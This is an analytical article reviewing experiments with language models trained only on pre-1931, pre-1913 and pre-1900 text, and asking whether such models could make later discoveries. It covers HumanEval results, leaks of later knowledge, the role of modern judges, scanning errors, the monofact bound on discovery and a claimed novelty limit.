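One test measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to the model. Surprise here is the number of bits per byte that the model would need to encode a description, which is high when the model gives the actual words a low probability. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that the cutoff had an effect, but it is weak evidence about foresight, because a description of a satellite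 launch might be surprising for its vocabulary even to a model that predicted people would reach space.

### Learning Python from the prompt

The Python test bears more directly on whether models can show knowledge that their pretraining data do not contain. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to test old-text models of increasing size and matching models trained on modern text. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the problem. A model trained on old text had to learn what Python it could from these examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded (pass@100).

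The results are in a chart without exact figures. Its scale stops at 25%, so even the web-trained models seem to have solved at most about a quarter of the problems. The old-text models did much worse, though they improved slowly but steadily as training computation grew from roughly $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ operations.

All the models' correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a slightly changed copy of a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus sign.

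Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the model had 100 attempts, and a model that mostly copies the previous function and occasionally alters a character would sometimes make the right change by luck. It would help to know how often the model changed the plus to a minus, compared with other equally easy edits. The training text also covered the underlying idea, since ciphers that shift the alphabet are ancient and books from before 1931 explain how to undo them. It lacked the notation, but the prompt supplied that.

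The slow improvement is probably the more important result. If it continues, much larger old-text models should be able to write longer programs, which would be harder to explain as lucky edits. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text for a later one. In June, the project's model list, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, contained only 13-billion-parameter models, and in mid-September the announcement still described the larger model as a plan. There is no sign it has appeared since.

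### Roosevelt and other leaks

Old text is hard to keep free of later knowledge. A library may record the wrong date for a book, and a genuine old book may carry a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter that removes documents containing anachronistic sequences of words, but it missed some.

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932. It also listed three of Roosevelt's laws, two of them with the wrong year, and said his presidency lasted from 1933 to 1937, though he served until 1945. That last mistake would make sense if the model had learned from a few misdated documents of the mid-1930s. Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge in one place to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters and in another to the final model. They also say the final model knows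 some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Leaked later text of this kind doesn't help a model with Python, but it is a bigger problem for tests of scientific discovery, because a single sentence in a later editor's footnote could contain the decisive idea. A filter might miss that sentence, and researchers would be less likely to notice the leak than if the model named a president from after its cutoff date. To show that a model had discovered something, they would need to search the training text for the idea in every wording people have used for it.

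### GPT-1900 and the quantum

Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's question with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), Hla asked the model to explain the observations behind some of the major discoveries of early twentieth-century physics.

The model partly succeeded. It sometimes stated that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, the central idea of Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect. It also suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. But it did not derive either theory, and Hla considers it too small for meaningful reasoning.

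Why these ideas are hard to reach is the subject of *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), which uses Max Planck's work on the glow of hot objects. Classical physics implies that the energy per unit volume at frequency $\nu$ and temperature $T$ is

$$u(\nu)=\frac{8\pi\nu^2}{c^3}\,kT$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This grows without limit as the frequency rises, so any warm object would contain infinite energy. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy only in amounts of $E=h\nu$, where $h$ is a new constant. This multiplies the classical formula by

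$$\frac{x}{e^x-1},\qquad x=\frac{h\nu}{kT}$$

The factor is 0.95 when $x$ is 0.1, so the two theories almost agree at low frequencies. When $x$ is 10, it is about 0.0005, and the infinity disappears.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* argues that nothing in classical mechanics allowed Planck's assumption. If so, generalising from data and deducing from known principles may not be enough for such a discovery, because the scientist has to change the space of possible explanations. The paper notes that Zahavy had made a similar argument about general relativity.

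Planck actually worked in two steps. He first found a formula that fitted the measurements, by combining one that worked at high frequencies with one that worked at low frequencies, and then looked for an assumption that would justify it. A computer could do the first step by fitting curves. The second step looks like a jump, but the argument doesn't show that a language model can't make one. A model that produces many odd assumptions might produce Planck's too. It would then have to recognise which one was worth keeping, and GPT-1900 had help with that.

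### When the model was its own judge

Hla first tried to improve the model's answers without any outside judge. One attempt rewarded the model for confident predictions, using the self-certainty reward that Intuitor had used on modern models, but the training collapsed.

Another attempt used *power sampling*, which favours answers that the model considers likely as a whole. It draws an answer $y$ with probability

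$$q(y)\propto p(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for the complete answer. GPT-1900's answers became repetitive. Simple numbers can show how this happens. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ sensible answers to a question, each with a probability of almost $2^{-100}$, and $2^{23}$ repetitive ones, each with a probability of $2^{-30}$. Each repetitive answer is far more likely than any one sensible answer, yet ordinary sampling gives a repetitive answer less than 1% of the time, because there are so many more sensible ones. With $\alpha=2$, the total weight of the sensible answers falls to about $2^{-100}$ and that of the repetitive ones to $2^{-37}$, so practically every answer is repetitive.

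Both methods assume that the model's probabilities favour good answers, but a test of GPT-1900 gives reason to doubt this. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested its base version on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It scored 23.9%, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. If a model's probabilities favour the right answers to school science questions no more often than chance, rewarding it for greater confidence in its answers is unlikely to teach it physics. The questions were written for modern children, so the score may understate what the model knew about the physics of its own time.

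### What the judge and the prompts supplied

Hla then used a modern language model to judge the answers. Its training data include the discoveries that light comes in quanta and that gravity resembles acceleration, so it will probably rate an argument higher when the conclusion is right, even if the grading is meant to reward only clear reasoning.

Suppose GPT-1900 offers 200 speculations about light, and one of them is that light comes in separate packets. Picking that one out takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits of information. A physicist in 1900 would have had to get those bits from experiments or a long argument. A judge who already knows the answer can supply those bits through a few scores, and training then makes the chosen answer more common. Success would show that the model could produce the idea, because it would have had to do so before the judge could reward it, but not that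 the model could tell the idea was better than the other 199.

Hla also used modern instruction data to teach the model to answer questions. Such data can introduce modern facts, and even without them it can convey how a present-day writer approaches a scientific problem. For example, questioning the assumptions behind a contradiction would be a useful habit here, but after this training it would be hard to tell whether the model had learned it from nineteenth-century scientists or from the instruction data.

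The prompts were also leading, because they described the observations that later turned out to matter and left out the hundreds of other puzzles that occupied physicists in 1900. Some of the observations may not have been available then. The finding that brighter light ejects more electrons from a metal but doesn't give each one more energy dates from 1902. Giving a model this finding and asking what it implies about light leaves the model much less to work out, because the question points to the assumption that has to change.

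These objections need more than one remedy. A prompt could list many true puzzles and false leads from the period without marking which are important. The judge could be a program that compares a proposed formula with measurements from before the cutoff, such as those of Mercury's orbit for general relativity. This program would reward agreement with nature without relying on the modern theory, but it could only judge proposals precise enough to calculate with, and GPT-1900 was far from producing those.

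Talkie's conversational version has a milder form of the same problem. Levine and colleagues took its first instruction data from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version's answers read like web articles made of numbered lists. Levine and colleagues hope that later old-text models will be good enough to serve as judges themselves.

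### TypewriterLM

Luo and colleagues tried harder to keep modern influence out of the instruction training of their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and first learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They accepted an answer only if all its words came from a passage in the old text, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers. TypewriterLM then learned from these to write questions for other answers, and a filter kept about 288,000 question-answer pairs.

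A language model still chose which pairs to keep, so the data may reflect some modern preferences, but the model could not add modern words to the text. The instruction-tuned model was comparable to other historical models that had learned from modern ones.

The cutoff also seems to have held reasonably well. On a test with 2,344 historical events, TypewriterLM and other historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while the modern Llama-3.1-8B assigned about the same probability to events from all periods. Luo and colleagues caution that they can't guarantee they removed every leak from the scanned text.

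TypewriterLM has the closest cutoff of these models to the one Hassabis proposed for the Einstein test, only two years later, but it is far from capable enough to pass. Its training text is in English, while Einstein and most of the people he drew on wrote in other languages. If it failed to find general relativity, the reason might therefore be that it had never seen the necessary mathematics.

### Small models, bad scans and missing knowledge

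A historical model may fail for at least three reasons: it may be too small, its training text may be full of scanning errors, or that text may lack the knowledge it needs. Luo and colleagues' test scores give some idea of how much these reasons matter. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene. The table gives base models' accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score about 25% on each test.

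| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 XL has about a fifth as many parameters as TypewriterLM but does better on two of the tests and about equally well on the third. Qwen3-4B is only slightly larger than GPT-1900 and gets more than twice as many answers right. Among the historical models, the larger ones do better, but they were also trained on more text, with later cutoffs, so the table doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from size.

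Talkie and its twin allow a better comparison because they are the same size and used the same amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but its lead on knowledge tests shrank by about half when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from poor scans and from differences in subject matter. Software had turned images of the old pages into text, often badly. In a scanned page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald" became "e^merald" and some lines were almost unreadable. To measure the effect of these errors, they trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the uncorrected software transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance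 of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

That is a large handicap, unrelated to how old the knowledge is. Better scanning software exists, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts into old pages, because it uses a modern language model to guess smudged words. They are building their own software to avoid this.

Another comparison also suggests that missing knowledge is not what holds talkie back. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models can represent the past, so later knowledge should be no advantage, yet talkie did worse than recent reasoning models on free-response questions. Those models scored above 90% on questions about facts and missing words, while talkie's instruction-tuned version struggled with the complexity of even the missing-word questions. It did better than GPT-4o and other open models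 at writing passages that might have appeared in a given context, but was only modestly good at imitating the style of a particular decade. If a model struggles with the form of a question about its own period, its failure on a question about the future is weak evidence that the answer was out of reach.

Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical model only in its training cutoff. Researchers could come closer to that comparison by training a third model, alongside talkie and its twin, on web text with the same scanning errors added. Any remaining difference between that model and talkie would have to come from what the texts are about.

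### Facts that appear only once

Two papers from November 2026 make general claims about how training text affects a model's ability to make discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that what a model can discover depends on the share of facts it saw exactly once.

The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 15 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 15%. Many one-off sightings suggest that there are many species still to find. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a fact that appears once a "monofact", and define the monofact rate as

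$$\hat\mu=\frac{\text{number of statements that appear exactly once}}{\text{number of training documents}}$$

Kalai and Vempala had earlier linked this rate to false statements. A well-calibrated model assigns statements roughly the probability they have in the world that produced its training text. If that world contains many statements the model hasn't seen, the model must also assign some probability to unseen statements, most of which will be false.

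Uzunoglu and colleagues add that some unseen statements are more plausible than others. They suppose that there is a "frontier" of candidates, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. If $\varepsilon$ is the model's calibration error and $\rho$ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, then for a large training set

$$\alpha(1-\rho)(\hat\mu-\varepsilon)\ \le\ \text{expected probability of a discovery}\ \le\ \beta(\hat\mu+\varepsilon)$$

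Suppose $\hat\mu$ is 20%, candidates are between 10% and 30% likely to be true, half of the unseen statements are on the frontier, and the calibration error is negligible. Discoveries would then make up between 1% and 6% of what the model produces. If frontier candidates are true 10% of the time, the model will also produce nine false ones for each discovery.

The experiments used two modern models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of a crystal with its composition hidden, and had to name the exact material. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. A monofact here was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. In the other task,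 the model had to propose a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a specified level of activity in three cell types.

As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, both models found more correct answers in both tasks. This held whether the models had one attempt or 16, and for gpt-oss-20b it also held with different amounts of written reasoning. In a test on unseen materials from the same database as the training set, the number of false answers also rose, as the theory predicts. Training on the same examples three or five times removed the trend, apparently because it worsened the models' calibration.

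A training set with more monofacts usually covers more kinds of material, which could explain the result by itself. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every training set had 10,000 examples from exactly 5,000 combinations of elements, and the trend remained. However, in this version, adding monofacts also increases the number of examples for each remaining combination. Each combination has two examples when there are no monofacts, but at 40% monofacts, 4,000 combinations have one example each and the other 1,000 have six. The models may have learned something useful from seeing several related materials together.

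The theory's implications for a discovery like general relativity are less clear. The theory defines true statements as those that the source of the training documents could have produced. This definition suits a database of materials, where the missing entries resemble the existing ones, but the physics papers of 1911 were not a random sample from a collection that also contained Einstein's theory of 1915. The bound also does not apply directly to a system that searches and checks its results. AlphaZero, for example, had no human games to learn from, so there were no facts that appeared once in its training data.

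Nobody seems to have tested monofacts on a historical model. The result on repeated training is one reason to try, since historical text is scarce and developers are tempted to train on it more than once. TypewriterLM's training made about 2.6 passes through its collection. But the experiments on repetition concern fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, and it is unclear whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

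### A claimed limit on novelty

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), by contrast, claim in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that language models can't reliably go beyond their training distribution at all. They place a task beyond the "novelty horizon" if it requires extrapolation outside the range of the training examples, causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or information from after the training cutoff.

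Their evidence is an experiment on a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. They measured the real circuit, then had a language model write a script to generate similar data, once with only basic figures and once with the full experimental procedure. The generated data were easy to tell from the real measurements. Measurement noise made the resistance in the real data differ from the Ohm's law value by about 0.006 ohms, while the difference in the generated data was about $5\times10^{-17}$ ohms. With the full procedure, the script produced only voltages below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect, and the values had an unrealistic distribution.

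A difference of $5\times10^{-17}$ is about the size of a computer's rounding error, so the script presumably calculated one quantity from the others. That simulates a measurement poorly, but a programmer could fix this by adding separate noise to the voltage and the current. The wrong voltage range is a more serious error. Still, one circuit is very little evidence for a limit on all language models of this type.

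The task is also a strange test of discovery. Nobody can know the noise in a particular sensor on a particular day without measuring it, so a human physicist who had to invent the readings would get them wrong too. A mathematical proof can be worked out from the training text, and general relativity partly can, but the sensor noise cannot.

The definition's first condition would also count even ordinary successes on new questions as beyond the horizon, because a language model's training examples have so many dimensions that almost any new example lies outside the region enclosed by the old ones. Models have also succeeded at tasks whose answers appeared only after their training cutoffs, including the materials that Uzunoglu and colleagues used and the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026. Talkie's correct cipher program is a much smaller example, in a programming language that did not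 exist when Talkie's training text was written.
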